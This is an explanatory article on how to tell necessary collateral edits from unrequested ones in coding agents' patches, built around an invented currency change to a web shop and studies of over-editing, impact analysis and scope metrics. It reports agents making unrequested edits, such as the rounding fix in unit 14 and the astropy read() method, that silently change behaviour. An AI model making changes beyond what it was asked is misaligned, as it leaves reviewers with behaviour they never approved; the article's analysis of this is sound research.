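# Necessary collateral edits and unrequested changes in delegated coding tasks

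## Background: a requested change and the edits that come with it

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in plain English, reads and edits a program's files, and runs commands until the task looks finished. The request usually names one change, but the agent usually makes several, because changing one part of a program can break the parts that depend on it until they are updated too. Agents also make changes that nothing in the request calls for, such as adding extra checks, tidying names or repairing nearby code.

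The requested edit directly carries out the request, and every other edit the agent returns is a collateral edit. A collateral edit is consequential if the request makes it necessary, and discretionary otherwise. People who read an agent's work, score agents or train them want to tell the two kinds apart.

### The parts of a software project

A repository stores a project's code, its other files and each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. Most of the code consists of functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs, called arguments, and do one job. A function's first line, its signature, lists the arguments. Any code that uses the function is a caller and has to supply the arguments it requires. Code in one file normally has to import a function from another file before using it. In Python, the language of the example below, an import statement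 finds the other file's code and gives it a local name, as Python's *The import system* explains.

When a function's signature changes, every caller that still uses the old form is wrong. According to the Python reference manual, a call that leaves out an argument with no default value raises an error, but this happens only when that line runs, so a broken caller can sit in a repository for months if nobody runs it. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) counted broken callers for 1,455 AI-written refactorings (rewrites that are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged) and found none for 1,349 of them. The other 106 broke at least one caller, and the worst cases were in a small number of files.

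A test suite is a set of small programs that run the project's code and check that the results are correct. It covers only what its writers thought to check, so most projects have lines that no test runs. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds the project and runs the tests whenever somebody commits a change (saves it to the repository's history).

Some files in a repository are generated, meaning that a script writes them from other files. Most projects use libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote. A short file called the manifest lists the libraries a project uses directly. The package manager writes a longer file, the lockfile, which records the exact version of everything it installed, including the libraries that those libraries need. *package-lock.json*, a manual page for npm, the main JavaScript package manager, advises projects to commit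 the lockfile so that teammates and continuous integration install exactly the same things. A formatter rearranges spacing and line breaks into a house style without altering what the code does. Many projects run the formatter from a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set moment such as just before a commit, so a programmer who changes two lines of an old file may find that the hook has reformatted forty more.

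A patch is the full line-by-line difference between the repository before and after the work. Reviewers read the patch but rarely the whole program. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) divides patches into units. A unit is one contiguous block of changed lines in a file, or one new or deleted file, that a person could revert on its own. Dividing a patch this way lets a reviewer or a program check separately whether each unit was necessary.

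### Delegating a task and checking what comes back

A person who delegates a coding task describes the result and leaves the agent to decide which files to open, what to change and when to stop. The work often comes back as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody accepts ("merges") or rejects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents. Of those merged, 15.4% had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer, either rounds of feedback or commits by a human. The rest were merged without it, perhaps because the reviewer read the patch and was satisfied, or perhaps because nobody checked it closely.

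Tests do some of the checking, but a patch that passes them may still be unfit to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review agents' patches as they would in ordinary work. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches. One reason they could give was that a patch had broken unrelated code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to current agents.

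A scope metric, which scores how closely a patch keeps to what the user requested, is meant to cover part of that gap. Benchmarks can report it beside the share of tasks solved, review tools can use it to flag suspicious units, and developers can include it in the reward used to train the next model.

The simplest way to measure the scope of an edit is by its size. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest repair, and measured how far each model's repair went beyond it. They call the excess over-editing. In their opening example, changing one line fixes the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions pass the same five tests. The longer version takes more time to review, because the reviewer must work out what the new lines do and whether they are safe,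 and it can hide errors that the tests don't catch. Under-editing is the opposite fault, leaving out a change that the request needs.

Size works as a measure there because the whole job fits inside one function. In a repository, a correct change may have to be long, and a fair metric has to allow for that. The grading rubric in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a label for extra edits that exempts "mechanically required collateral", meaning the imports, helper functions and type definitions that the target function uses. Callers aren't on that list because the target function doesn't use them. An updated caller gets the label unless the human author's patch contains a matching edit.

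### Fourteen units in a web shop

This section uses an invented example. A web shop written in Python has a function, `format_price`, that turns a number into text for customers. For example, `format_price(19.5)` gives "$19.50". The shop is about to sell in euros, and the user tells an agent, "Make format_price take a required currency argument." After this change, the correct call is `format_price(19.5, "EUR")`, and the old call is an error. The agent returns a patch of fourteen units.

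| Unit | Where | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pricing.py` | `format_price` has its new signature, and the opening lines of its body now look up the currency's symbol |
| 2 | `cart.py` | The call on the shopping-cart page passes a currency |
| 3 | `invoice.py` | The call on the invoice passes a currency |
| 4 | `email.py` | The call in the order-confirmation email passes a currency; no test covers this line |
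| 5 | `invoice.py` | A new import fetches the shop's currency setting, which unit 3 passes on |
| 6 | test file | An existing test, written for the one-argument call, now passes a currency |
| 7 | test file | A new test checks a price in euros |
| 8 | reference page | The documentation shows the new call in place of the old one |
| 9 | type-stub file | The project's script has regenerated this file, a list of signatures for code-checking tools, which the project keeps in the repository |
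| 10 | manifest and lockfile | A currency library, which the new `format_price` uses |
| 11 | `cart.py` | A commit hook has run the formatter over some old lines |
| 12 | `invoice.py` | A local variable has a new name; all its uses sit within one block |
| 13 | `pricing.py` | Further down `format_price`, a guard returns an empty string if the price is `None`, Python's mark for a missing value |
| 14 | `pricing.py` | A neighbouring function, which works out discounts, has a fix to its rounding |

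Unit 10 departs slightly from the definition because it combines two separate files, the manifest and the lockfile. A single package manager command writes both, and neither is much use without the other.

Unit 1 is the requested edit and the other thirteen are collateral. Few reviewers would object to units 2 and 3, since the cart and the invoice would crash without them. Nobody asked for unit 14. The units in between are harder to classify. Unit 7 looks like an extra unless the project's written rules require a test for every new behaviour. The agent did not decide to make unit 11.

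How far a change spreads can be partly predicted from its kind. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a system that helps agents keep track of long projects. When the agent changes a signature, the system searches the repository for source code, tests and documentation that the change may affect. In the web shop, these would be places like units 2 to 4, 6 and 8. An edit to a function's body alone does not normally start the search. The search returns only candidates, and the agent should either edit each relevant one or record why it needs no edit.

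Units 4 and 14 are each a line or two long, and both are in code that the request does not mention. The test suite passes with or without either one. A metric based on size, the wording of the request or the tests therefore cannot distinguish them, even though the user needs unit 4 and never asked for unit 14.

### Two errors a metric can make

Suppose the metric flags unit 4. A person who reads the flag is irritated for a minute, but an agent trained on the score learns not to edit `email.py`. The tests still pass, and the next customer to place an order gets no confirmation because the program stops with an error about a missing argument. Goel and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to trim finished patches automatically. Their procedure removed any code unit that could be deleted without causing the agent's own tests or the repository's existing tests to fail. About one patch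 in nine then no longer solved its task, and most of the wrongly removed units were code that none of those tests ran.

A training reward can do the same harm. Zhu and colleagues gave a failed repair a reward of −0.2 and a working repair 0.1 − *e*, where *e* is how many more tokens (the words and symbols of the code) the edit changes than the smallest repair does, as a fraction of the function's length. Once *e* passes 0.3, a working repair gets a lower reward than a failed one. That is defensible for a single function with a known one-line fix, because nearly all the extra changes are unnecessary. But if the formula were applied to the web shop with unit 1 alone as the smallest repair, the updated callers would all count against the agent, and a patch that leaves the shop working could score below one that does not.

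Agents already miss some of the edits that a requested change requires. *Update from Hell* (2026), which had agents upgrade the libraries of existing projects, describes cases where an agent identified the right change but missed wrappers, helpers or callers that depended on it. In one bug from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), three well-known agents found the right function and converted its input to text at the top, but didn't make the necessary changes to the comparisons further down.

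Now suppose the metric accepts unit 14. The rounding fix may well be correct, but some discounts in the shop now come out a cent different, and the reviewer was reading the patch with currencies in mind. The accounting system may have been compensating for the old rounding. Nobody checked, because the reviewer took the clean scope score to mean that there was nothing else to check. Such changes in behaviour are common. Goel and colleagues probed 3,559 agent-written code units that were not needed to pass the tests, and 44.6% of them changed the program's behaviour in a way that the human developer's patch did not.

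*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes how one such edit arose. An agent was asked to add a `header_rows` argument to a table writer in astropy, an astronomy library. Working alone, it did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a second set-up, the agent worked with a reviewer and a critic, both AI models. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic let the question through, and the agent added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting that the issue had not mentioned. The resulting 32-line patch failed. Astropy had tests that could catch the problem, but the web shop has none for its discounts, so the new rounding would go live in a commit whose message mentions only currencies.

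## Forced and discretionary edits defined

Programmers often defend an extra edit by saying that the change forced it. That can mean that the requested change would fail without the edit, or that they would not have made the edit without the request. Both are true of an updated caller, so the two claims are easy to confuse. Only the second is true of a reformatted line or a repair to a test that somebody else broke.

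### The terms

The request is the change the user asked for, as worded, plus anything the repository's own rules add to it. If a written rule said that every new behaviour needs a test, the euro test (unit 7) would be part of the request even though the user didn't mention it. *CodePlan* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to carry one change through a whole repository. It calls the requested edit (unit 1 in the web shop) a "seed edit" and the changes that follow "derived edits".

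The request can force a consequential edit through the code, the project's practice or its tools. Some consequential edits are derived edits, which update code that depends on the changed code, as units 2 to 4 do. Others are tool-imposed, meaning that a formatter, package manager or code generator makes them without any decision by the agent. A discretionary edit can be an improvement that the user is glad to have. An agent can also make a forced edit incorrectly, for example by passing the wrong currency to a caller that it had to update. The rules of a scope metric have to settle whether a forced edit needs any further permission.

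### Need and cause

A request needs an edit if removing that edit from the finished patch would stop the requested change from working. The request caused the edit if nobody would have made it in the same repository on the same day without the request.

The cause test depends on whether the agent made a free choice between the request and the edit. The user wants a required currency argument, so the call in `cart.py` has to change, which puts `cart.py` in the commit, and the hook then runs the formatter over it. None of these steps involves a free choice. The request also led the agent to open `pricing.py`, but the agent then saw a line there that looked wrong and chose to fix the rounding. That line was already wrong before the request, and any colleague could have fixed it then.

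| Edit | Does the request fail without it? | Did the request cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated call in `email.py` (unit 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Reformatted old lines in `cart.py` (unit 11) | No | Yes |
| Repair to a test that was failing before the agent started | Yes, if the failing test blocks the merge | No |
| Rounding fix (unit 14) | No | No |

The call in `email.py` was correct until unit 1 made it wrong.

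Anyone could restore the old spacing in the reformatted lines without affecting how the shop runs. The request still caused the reformatting, but it affected only the timing, because the next commit to `cart.py` would have triggered the same changes.

The rounding fix is an awkward case because it may be correct. If the old rounding was wrong, the shop needs the fix, but the requested change doesn't depend on it, because `format_price` turns a number into text however the discounts are rounded.

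### A build that was already broken

Suppose a colleague merged a change to the shop's delivery code on Monday, and one of the delivery tests has failed ever since. On Tuesday the agent finishes the currency work. None of its fourteen units touches deliveries, but continuous integration runs the whole test suite and reports a failure. If that run is a required status check, the failure can block merging, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains. So the agent repairs the delivery test, which adds a fifteenth unit to the patch. The repair is necessary because customers won't see euro prices until somebody makes it. But the request did not create the need for the repair, since a request to correct a spelling mistake would have run into the same obstacle.

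This situation is common enough among human programmers that researchers have studied it. Huang, Alencar da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, define an unrelated build failure as one that the current push (the upload of commits that triggered the build) did not cause. They distinguish these failures from flaky tests, which pass and fail at random on the same code. They used developers' comments to identify 10,316 probably unrelated failures among 77,354 in seven Apache Software Foundation projects. The median time between the failure notice and a developer's comment that the failure was unrelated ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours across the projects. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting rather than working, but throughout it nobody had said publicly whether the patch was at fault.

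In one case from the data-warehouse project Hive, about 19 hours passed before developers confirmed that the failing tests were unrelated to a component's version update. They then said they would commit the update anyway. Because they could commit despite the failures, they did not need to repair the tests first. The same repair would be necessary in a repository that blocks merges when tests fail.

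*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google tool that proposes repairs when tests fail on a developer's change. It skips known flaky tests and tests that were already failing in the repository, partly because unrelated suggestions confuse developers. An agent can identify the existing failures by running the checks on the repository as it was before the work began. But if an old failure stops the test run early, it can hide a mistake in the new work.

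The repair is discretionary, even if the merge depends on it, because the request did not create the need for it. The agent can instead report the broken test and leave it to the colleague, who may already be partway through a different repair. It has no such alternative with `email.py`, because that call broke a minute ago in the agent's own copy of the code and nobody else knows about it.

### Who or what decides that an edit is needed

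An edit is necessary only relative to an oracle, which is whatever decides that a state of the repository is acceptable, such as a build, a test suite, or a reviewer. Goel and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *S* be the repository with the finished patch, let *S* ⊖ *u* be that repository with unit *u* reverted, and let *O* be 1 for a state the oracle accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Then *n*(*u*) = 1 − *O*(*S* ⊖ *u*), and a unit is needed when *n*(*u*) is 1. The share of a patch's units that are needed is its necessity precision.

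The paper's example is a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error. A hypothetical agent makes four edits: the fix, an input type check, a debug logging line, and a renamed local variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the necessity precision is one in four.

Different oracles can give very different answers about the same code. Goel and colleagues examined the patches that human developers had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks. Judged by the benchmark's tests, 33% of the developers' code units were unneeded. For each of these units, the researchers had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran the scripts with the unit, without it, and on the developer's version. They counted a unit as needed if removing it moved the behaviour away from the developer's version.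 Under this stronger oracle, only 3% of the developers' units were unneeded.

The comparison between agents and humans also changed direction. Agents' average necessity precision for code was 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers' with the tests alone, and 4.5 points lower with the stronger oracle. Part of that reversal comes from using the developer's patch as the standard. Any developer unit that changes behaviour counts as needed, but an agent's unit counts only if it changes behaviour in the developer's direction. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed for both groups, the agents' average was 0.8 points higher. A claim that agents write more unneeded code than people therefore means little without a stated oracle.

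The formula also treats the rest of the patch as fixed. Removing the currency library (unit 10) breaks the new `format_price`, so any oracle that runs the function will class the library as needed. But the library is needed only because of how the agent wrote unit 1. The agent could have satisfied the user's request by storing a handful of currency symbols in `pricing.py` instead. Goel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of patch. In the first, no single unit can be removed, which a computer can check one unit at a time. The second is the smallest patch that the oracle would accept, which nobody can find in a real repository because there are too many combinations. Experiments that remove units can measure only the first.

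Automatic oracles miss some edits that people would insist on. *CodePlan* tested its system on changes that had to spread through three Python repositories. In two of them, Pyright, which checks Python code for type errors without running it, found no errors after the seed edit. A rival method that repaired only what Pyright flagged therefore made none of the further edits, although the real developers had made them. The same could happen in the web shop. If the user had asked for an optional currency argument that defaults to dollars, every old call would still be legal and every automatic check might pass, but the invoices would show a dollar sign in front of euro amounts.

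People judge that sort of mistake better than a type checker does, but they don't always agree with one another. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), four people labelled each of the 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Java projects, deciding among other things whether the line helped to fix the bug. A label stood if at least three of the four agreed. In production code, as opposed to tests and documentation, 14.3% of lines got no agreed label, mostly because the labellers disagreed about whether the line belonged to the fix or was unrelated. For about one line in seven, then, a scope metric had no settled answer to match. The labellers were researchers, and a project's own maintainers might have agreed more often.

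Because these oracles differ, "forced" has three grades. An edit is most clearly forced when the code breaks without it, as the shop does without units 2 to 4. It is less clearly forced when the program runs without it but the project's practice requires it. Nothing crashes if the reference page still shows the old call (unit 8), but a careful reviewer would send the patch back. An edit is least clearly forced when it exists only because a tool rewrites the file, as with the reformatting in unit 11. Some edits are forced in more than one way. The project's script writes the type-stub file in unit 9, the project's practice is to commit it, and in some projects an out-of-date stub would also make a type check fail.

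Tool-imposed edits count as consequential even when no oracle would detect their absence, because the request caused them and the agent did not choose them. The repair to Monday's delivery test does not count as consequential, even when the merge depends on it, because it does not trace back to the request. Under these definitions, an edit can be forced only if the request caused it, and its grade describes what happens if it is left out.

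### Necessary edits that carry no decision

*Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories* (Kawrykow and Robillard, 2011), the best-known study of edits that involve no decision, begins with a commit to Azureus, a media-sharing program written in Java. Java code is organized into classes, which are named bundles of data and functions, and these functions are called methods. The commit changed 77 methods in 55 classes and affected over 700 lines, none of them spacing or documentation. Software that rates commits by size might flag it as risky or as a sign that the program was decaying. According to the commit message, the developer had renamed the class `Constants` to `ConstantsV3` "to make it easier on my brain". Every other edit replaced the old name with the new one in code that used the class.

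Kawrykow and Robillard call such edits non-essential. By that they mean small changes that are cosmetic, that generally leave the program's behaviour alone, and that reveal little about what the code does or how its parts relate. Their catalogue has these kinds:

- updates to references after somebody renames a class, method, field, parameter or variable;
- new names for local variables;
- temporary variables that hold a value for use in a single later statement;
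- type names written out in full, or shortened, with no change of type;
- keywords added or removed where they have no effect, such as a redundant `this` (Java's word for the current object).

They also discarded changes to spacing and documentation before they counted anything, because existing tools could already filter those out.

They built a tool called DiffCat to find these edits in real projects. It compares the old and new versions of the code and lists the renames. Then it restores the old names throughout the new version and compares again. A line that differed in the first comparison but matches in the second was changed only by renames. The tool also works out what each name refers to, so it can tell a redundant `this` from one that changes the meaning.

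They ran it on 24,459 change sets (groups of files committed together) from seven open-source Java systems. Of 80,378 method updates, 7,211, or 9.0%, consisted entirely of non-essential changes. About seven-eighths of these 7,211 updates included references updated after a rename. The share of method updates that were entirely non-essential ranged from 2.6% in Azureus to 15.5% in Ant and Spring. It was 2.6% in commits that changed one to three methods and 14.2% in commits that changed twenty or more. Herbold and colleagues cite the 15.5% as a share of commits, but it is a share of method updates.

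The two authors checked 3,617 of the flagged method updates by hand and judged 98.8% of the tool's classifications correct. They designed the tool to flag only clear cases and did not estimate how many non-essential changes it missed, so the true shares are probably higher. *Enabling Precise Interpretations of Software Change Data* (Kawrykow, 2011), a longer version of the work, covers ten systems and over 30,000 change sets and gives a similar range of 2% to 16%.

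The word "non-essential" is odd here, because the program breaks without most of these edits. If the Azureus developer had renamed the class and left the 77 methods alone, the code would not have compiled. Kawrykow and Robillard acknowledge this, describing the updated references as "a necessary by-product of existing program structure". But they wanted to help tools that learn from a project's history, for example by noticing that programmers who change one method usually change a certain other method too, and automatic name changes are noise for that purpose. When they removed the non-essential updates from the data, one such tool's recommendations became about 10% more precise in the cases where the removal made a difference.

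In Kawrykow's thesis, an edit can be non-essential even if the program would behave differently without it. Suppose a Java method gains a local variable with the same name as one of the object's fields. Existing lines in the method that used the bare name for the field now refer to the variable, and unless `this` is added to each of them, the program's behaviour silently changes. Kawrykow classes the added `this` as non-essential because its only purpose is to keep the old behaviour after another change.

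The catalogue cannot serve as a list of forced edits, though, because it includes optional edits and omits some forced ones. It lists renamed local variables, such as unit 12, which is optional, alongside updated references. It leaves out the updated callers in units 2 to 4 because a new argument changes what the call does.

For a scope metric, the Azureus commit shows that patch size is a poor measure of how much an agent decided for itself. The commit was 700 lines long but contained one decision, the rename. If a user had asked an agent for that rename, a metric that counted lines would have scored the patch as a huge departure from a very short request, even though the agent had chosen nothing beyond what the user asked for. The rounding fix is tiny, but it was entirely the agent's choice.

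The effect of discounting such edits depends on the measurement. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines that agents and humans had added to 215 repositories, to see whose code other people modified sooner. It counted modifications in two ways, first including every change to a line and then ignoring changes to names, values and formatting. Ignoring those changes altered the size of the differences between agent and human code but never their direction. These comparisons pool hundreds of thousands of lines, so a few big renames have little effect on them. A scope metric scores one patch at a time, and a single rename can account for nearly all of a patch.

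Some forced edits involve a decision, and they deserve more of a reviewer's attention than a rename does. A rename leaves only one correct replacement for each use of the old name, but after the change to `format_price`, each caller could pass the shop's current currency, the currency of the particular order, or "EUR". The agent had to update the invoice, but it chose to pass the shop's current setting (units 3 and 5). So if a customer asks next year for a copy of an old invoice for $19.50, the shop will print it as €19.50.

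## Callers, overrides and imports that must follow a code change

Before the agent can pass a currency to the invoice, it has to discover that the invoice calls `format_price`. This is an example of change impact analysis, which starts from changed code and identifies other code that may need to change as a result. The practice is much older than coding agents. *CodePlan*, a 2023 system from Microsoft Research, is useful for studying it because it reduces the search to a short table of rules. The language model it used, GPT-4, is long out of date, but the rules still hold because they concern how code depends on other code.

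### How the analysis follows a change

The system first builds a dependency graph of the repository. Each node is a block of code, such as an import statement, a method, a class or a field (a piece of data that belongs to a class). Each link represents a relation between two blocks, such as "calls", "uses", "imports" or "overrides". A class overrides a method when it supplies its own version of one it would otherwise inherit from its base class, the class it builds on. In a language such as C#, the two versions must have matching signatures.

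The work then goes in steps:

1. The language model makes the requested edit.
2. The system compares the edited block with the old version and sorts the differences into "atomic changes", such as a changed method body, a changed signature or a new import.
3. A fixed rule for each atomic change determines which links the system follows. The blocks at the other end go on a list.
4. The model receives each listed block, together with the earlier edits that led there and the relation that connects them. It either edits the block or answers that the block needs no change.
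5. The system sorts each new edit in the same way, which may add more blocks to the list. When the list is empty, it runs an oracle (a build or a type checker), and any errors start another round.

These are the main rules:

| What changed | What goes on the list |
|---|---|
| The body of a method | Its callers, but only if the edit altered an object that they can reach |
| The signature of a method | Its callers, the methods it overrides and the methods that override it |
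| A field | Statements that use the field, the code that sets up new objects of the class, and related classes |
| An existing import | Statements that use the imported code |
| A new import or a new class | Nothing |

The rule for bodies applies most often. In *Properties of Signature Change Patterns*, Kim, Whitehead and Bevan examined the histories of seven C projects up to 2005 and found between 3.5 and 14.9 function body changes for every signature change. On average, about a quarter of the signature changes added a parameter, as the web shop's user wants to do.

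The rule for new imports assumes that no existing code uses the import yet. But if a programmer changes an existing `import numpy` to `import numpy as np`, every line that uses the name `numpy` breaks.

*CodePlan* illustrates the process with a library for complex numbers. The library's function `create_complex` used to return the real and imaginary parts as a plain pair. The new version takes an extra argument and returns an object of type `Complex`. In the user's repository, a method `func` calls `create_complex`, and a method `process` in another file calls `func`. The request is to adapt the repository to the new library.

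The model rewrites `func`, which now also returns a `Complex` object. In C#, a method's first line includes its return type, so the system records a changed signature and follows the "called by" link to `process`. `process` had read the two parts by position, as `c[0][0]` and `c[0][1]`, which no longer builds. The model is given both versions of `func` and a note that `process` calls it, and it changes the two expressions to `c.real` and `c.imag`. The signature of `process` stays the same and the edit changes nothing its callers can access, so the search ends after one hop.

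### The same rules in the web shop

Unit 1 changes the signature of `format_price`, so the rule lists all its callers, which are the calls in `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `email.py` (units 2 to 4) and the old test in unit 6. The analysis doesn't run the code, so it finds the email call even though no test covers that line. The function isn't in a class, so there are no overriding methods to check.

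The search works this well only if the callers name the function explicitly. A Python program can build a function's name at run time and use it to make the call, and a web page template can call a function from outside the Python files. *CodePlan* lists dynamic languages such as Python among its system's limitations. An agent that also searches the repository for the text "format_price" would catch some of the calls missing from the graph.

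How far the change spreads after that depends on where each caller gets its currency. If the cart page reads the shop's setting, the cart function's signature doesn't change. The system may still list the function's callers, because the text they receive could now contain a different symbol, but the model should answer that they need no change. If the agent instead adds a currency argument to the cart function, every caller has to supply one, and perhaps their callers too. Both patches can be correct, but the second may be several times longer.

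The rules in the table don't lead to unit 5, the import that fetches the currency setting. They go from changed code to the code that depends on it, but here the edited invoice call depends on the import. The import is still necessary, because without it the invoice code fails with an unknown-name error. A model usually adds the import while editing the call, and if it doesn't, a type checker catches the omission.

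### How many edits one request can force

*CodePlan* tested its system on real changes to six repositories. The researchers inspected the developers' versions by hand and counted the seed and derived edits.

| Change | Seed edits | Derived edits |
|---|---|---|
| New logging framework, first C# repository | 41 | 110 |
| New logging framework, second C# repository | 63 | 375 |
| New test framework, C# | 42 | 16 |
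| Python repository T-1 | 2 | 8 |
| Python repository T-2: new argument with a default value | 1 | 3 |
| Python repository T-3: new entry expected in a dictionary | 1 | 10 |

The 16 in the third row is almost certainly right, although the paper's table of statistics appears to give 160. The paper's results cover only 58 edited blocks in that repository, which is 42 plus 16, and the two tables agree exactly for the other five repositories.

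Derived edits therefore outnumber seed edits in five of the six cases, by as much as ten to one. A requested edit can also cover many places, as the high seed counts in the C# repositories show. For example, a request to replace a logging framework applies directly to dozens of places.

One task in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a collection of refactorings, requires edits to 244 files of NASA's F'Prime flight software. Most changes spread less far. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* counted 106 AI-written refactorings that affected at least one caller. Of these, 28 affected a single caller and 17 affected between 21 and 50. A scope metric with a fixed allowance of extra edits will be too generous for the first group and too strict for the second.

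### What a build misses

*CodePlan* compares impact analysis with a method that skips it, in which the model makes the requested edit, builds the project and repairs whatever the build reports. Both methods used the same model and background information. In the first logging migration, the model with impact analysis edited all 151 blocks that the developers had changed and no others, although it needed a second round to correct its mistakes inside them. With build-and-repair, it edited 82 of those blocks and 13 that the developers had left alone.

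One reason for the gap is that a build checks that code follows the rules of the language, but not that it behaves correctly. If a method that used to return True now returns False, the type is the same and the build succeeds, but every caller acts on the wrong answer. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro modernised an old PHP method that returned an error object when it received an unsupported option. The new version throws an exception instead, which halts any caller that does not catch it. The method's callers expect the error object, and nothing in the source code marks the new behaviour as a fault.

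Type checkers have the same blind spot. In the T-3 repository, a function called `send_request` takes a dictionary, which is a set of named values. After the seed edit, the function also requires a value named `api_endpoint` and stops with an error if it is missing. The developers edited ten other places to handle this change. Pyright flagged none of these places, because a dictionary without that entry still has the right type. By the grades in the previous section, these edits are as clearly forced as units 2 to 4, since the code fails without them.

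A build can also report the error in the wrong place. If the request changes the signature of an overriding method, the method no longer matches the base class, and the build reports the error at the overriding method. An agent that repairs the reported line restores the old signature, which undoes the request. The correct repair is to change the base class, which may then require changes to every other class that overrides the method.

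### What impact analysis gets wrong

*CodePlan* uses "change may-impact analysis" to list callers that might need an edit. The list usually includes code that needs none, so the language model has to make the final decision about each block.

The quality of that decision depends on the context the model is given. When the researchers withheld the earlier edits and the related code, the model missed 39 of the 151 blocks in the first logging migration. After three rounds of attempted repairs, it still missed 30 and had made 54 edits that the developers had not. In one example, the context did not show that a method called `GetUserSubscription` already existed, so the model wrote another. Some unrequested edits evidently happen because the model lacks relevant code from the repository, and a better search would prevent them.

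Six repositories is a small sample, and studies of more ordinary commits have had worse results. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, labelled the seed changes in 40 commits from Java projects and linked them to the changes they triggered, giving 192 linked pairs. In one commit, a counter changed from a plain integer to a type that several parts of a program can safely update at once. A counter of the new type has to be created before anything can use it, so the code that sets up the object had to change too.

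The researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the seed changes and a link to the repository before the commit, and asked which other pieces of code would have to change. The median precision (the share of its answers that were correct) and the median recall (the share of the affected code that it found) were both zero. When the prompt also contained the changed lines, GPT-5 did better on the easier commits, but the median stayed at zero. The set-up was harsh because GPT-5 had to read the code through web searches and could not run anything, and an answer counted only if it matched the full name exactly. A current agent working inside the repository has much better ways to find callers.

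A year later, the same group published a larger dataset in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026). They labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code in 263 bug-fixing commits: 498 as seeds, 1,327 as impacted and 106 as unrelated to the bug. They included only commits with at least one seed and one impacted change, so the ratio of about 2.7 impacted changes per seed is higher than in bug fixes generally.

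They then ran a simple impact analysis that looks one hop from each seed. On average, only 15.8% of the code it listed was truly impacted, and it found only 23.5% of the impacted code. It missed the rest partly because it ignored indirect links and could not trace anything from a newly added method. Three cooperating copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, raised both figures to about a third, still without access to the repository.

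Three people experienced in Java independently labelled the same 100 commits. On average, two labellers' sets overlapped by 50% for seed changes, 51% for impacted changes and 67% for unrelated changes. The labellers had more trouble deciding whether an edit carried out the request or followed from it than recognising an edit that did neither. A scope metric can avoid the harder distinction by accepting both requested and forced edits.

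### Three ways that one edit leads to another

Not every link between edits is a dependency that a graph can record. *CoEdPilot* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, distinguishes syntactic, semantic and logical propagation. It illustrates all three with a commit to the Go programming language's testing package, intended to select tests and speed benchmarks by flexible text patterns instead of simple name matching. The commit has three edits in the benchmark file and three similar ones in the test file. In each file, one adds a field to hold the pattern matcher, one fills that field and one uses it to choose what to run.

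In syntactic propagation, one edit causes a compilation error that another edit has to repair. Liu and colleagues' example is the new field and the line that fills it. Only the line can cause such an error, although they describe the dependency as mutual. Go does not compile a line that fills a nonexistent field, but it allows a program to leave a named field empty. If the programmer had added the field and forgotten to fill it, the code would have compiled and then probably crashed when it tried to use the matcher, so both edits are necessary.

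Semantic propagation links edits to code that does similar work, such as the new matching in the benchmark and test files. Neither file breaks if the other keeps the old method, so the second edit is necessary only if the request covers both files or the project's practice requires them to behave alike. If the user had mentioned only benchmarks, changing the tests to match would be sensible but discretionary. Likewise, if the web shop had a separate function for delivery charges with a hard-coded dollar sign, the agent should tell the user about it rather than change it, because the request names only `format_price`.

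Logical propagation means that one edit makes another possible, as the new field does for the new matching code. The matching code carries out the request and cannot work without the field, so the request forces the field, just as it forces the import in unit 5. A requested edit does not force every edit it makes possible. For example, a currency argument makes it possible to add a currency menu to the cart page, but the request doesn't call for one.

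### Missed callers and leftover code

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests whether agents finish this kind of work. Its 70 refactoring tasks require an agent to reorganise code, pass any new arguments through to the callers and remove definitions that are no longer needed. A patch must pass the tests, and a language model then checks it against a list of requirements written by experts.

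Every model would have passed between 60% and 80% of the tasks if judged by the tests alone. With the requirements included, the best score was 48.57%, by Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) lists the common failures as missed callers, leftover code and broken edge cases. Anthropic's Opus models improved their refactoring scores from under 20% to about 45% in the eight months before the study, and stronger models have appeared since, so current agents probably do better.

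Scores fell as the required changes grew, but rose slightly on tasks of more than 571 changed lines. Many of those tasks were mass renames, which, like the Azureus commit, change many lines but require only one decision.

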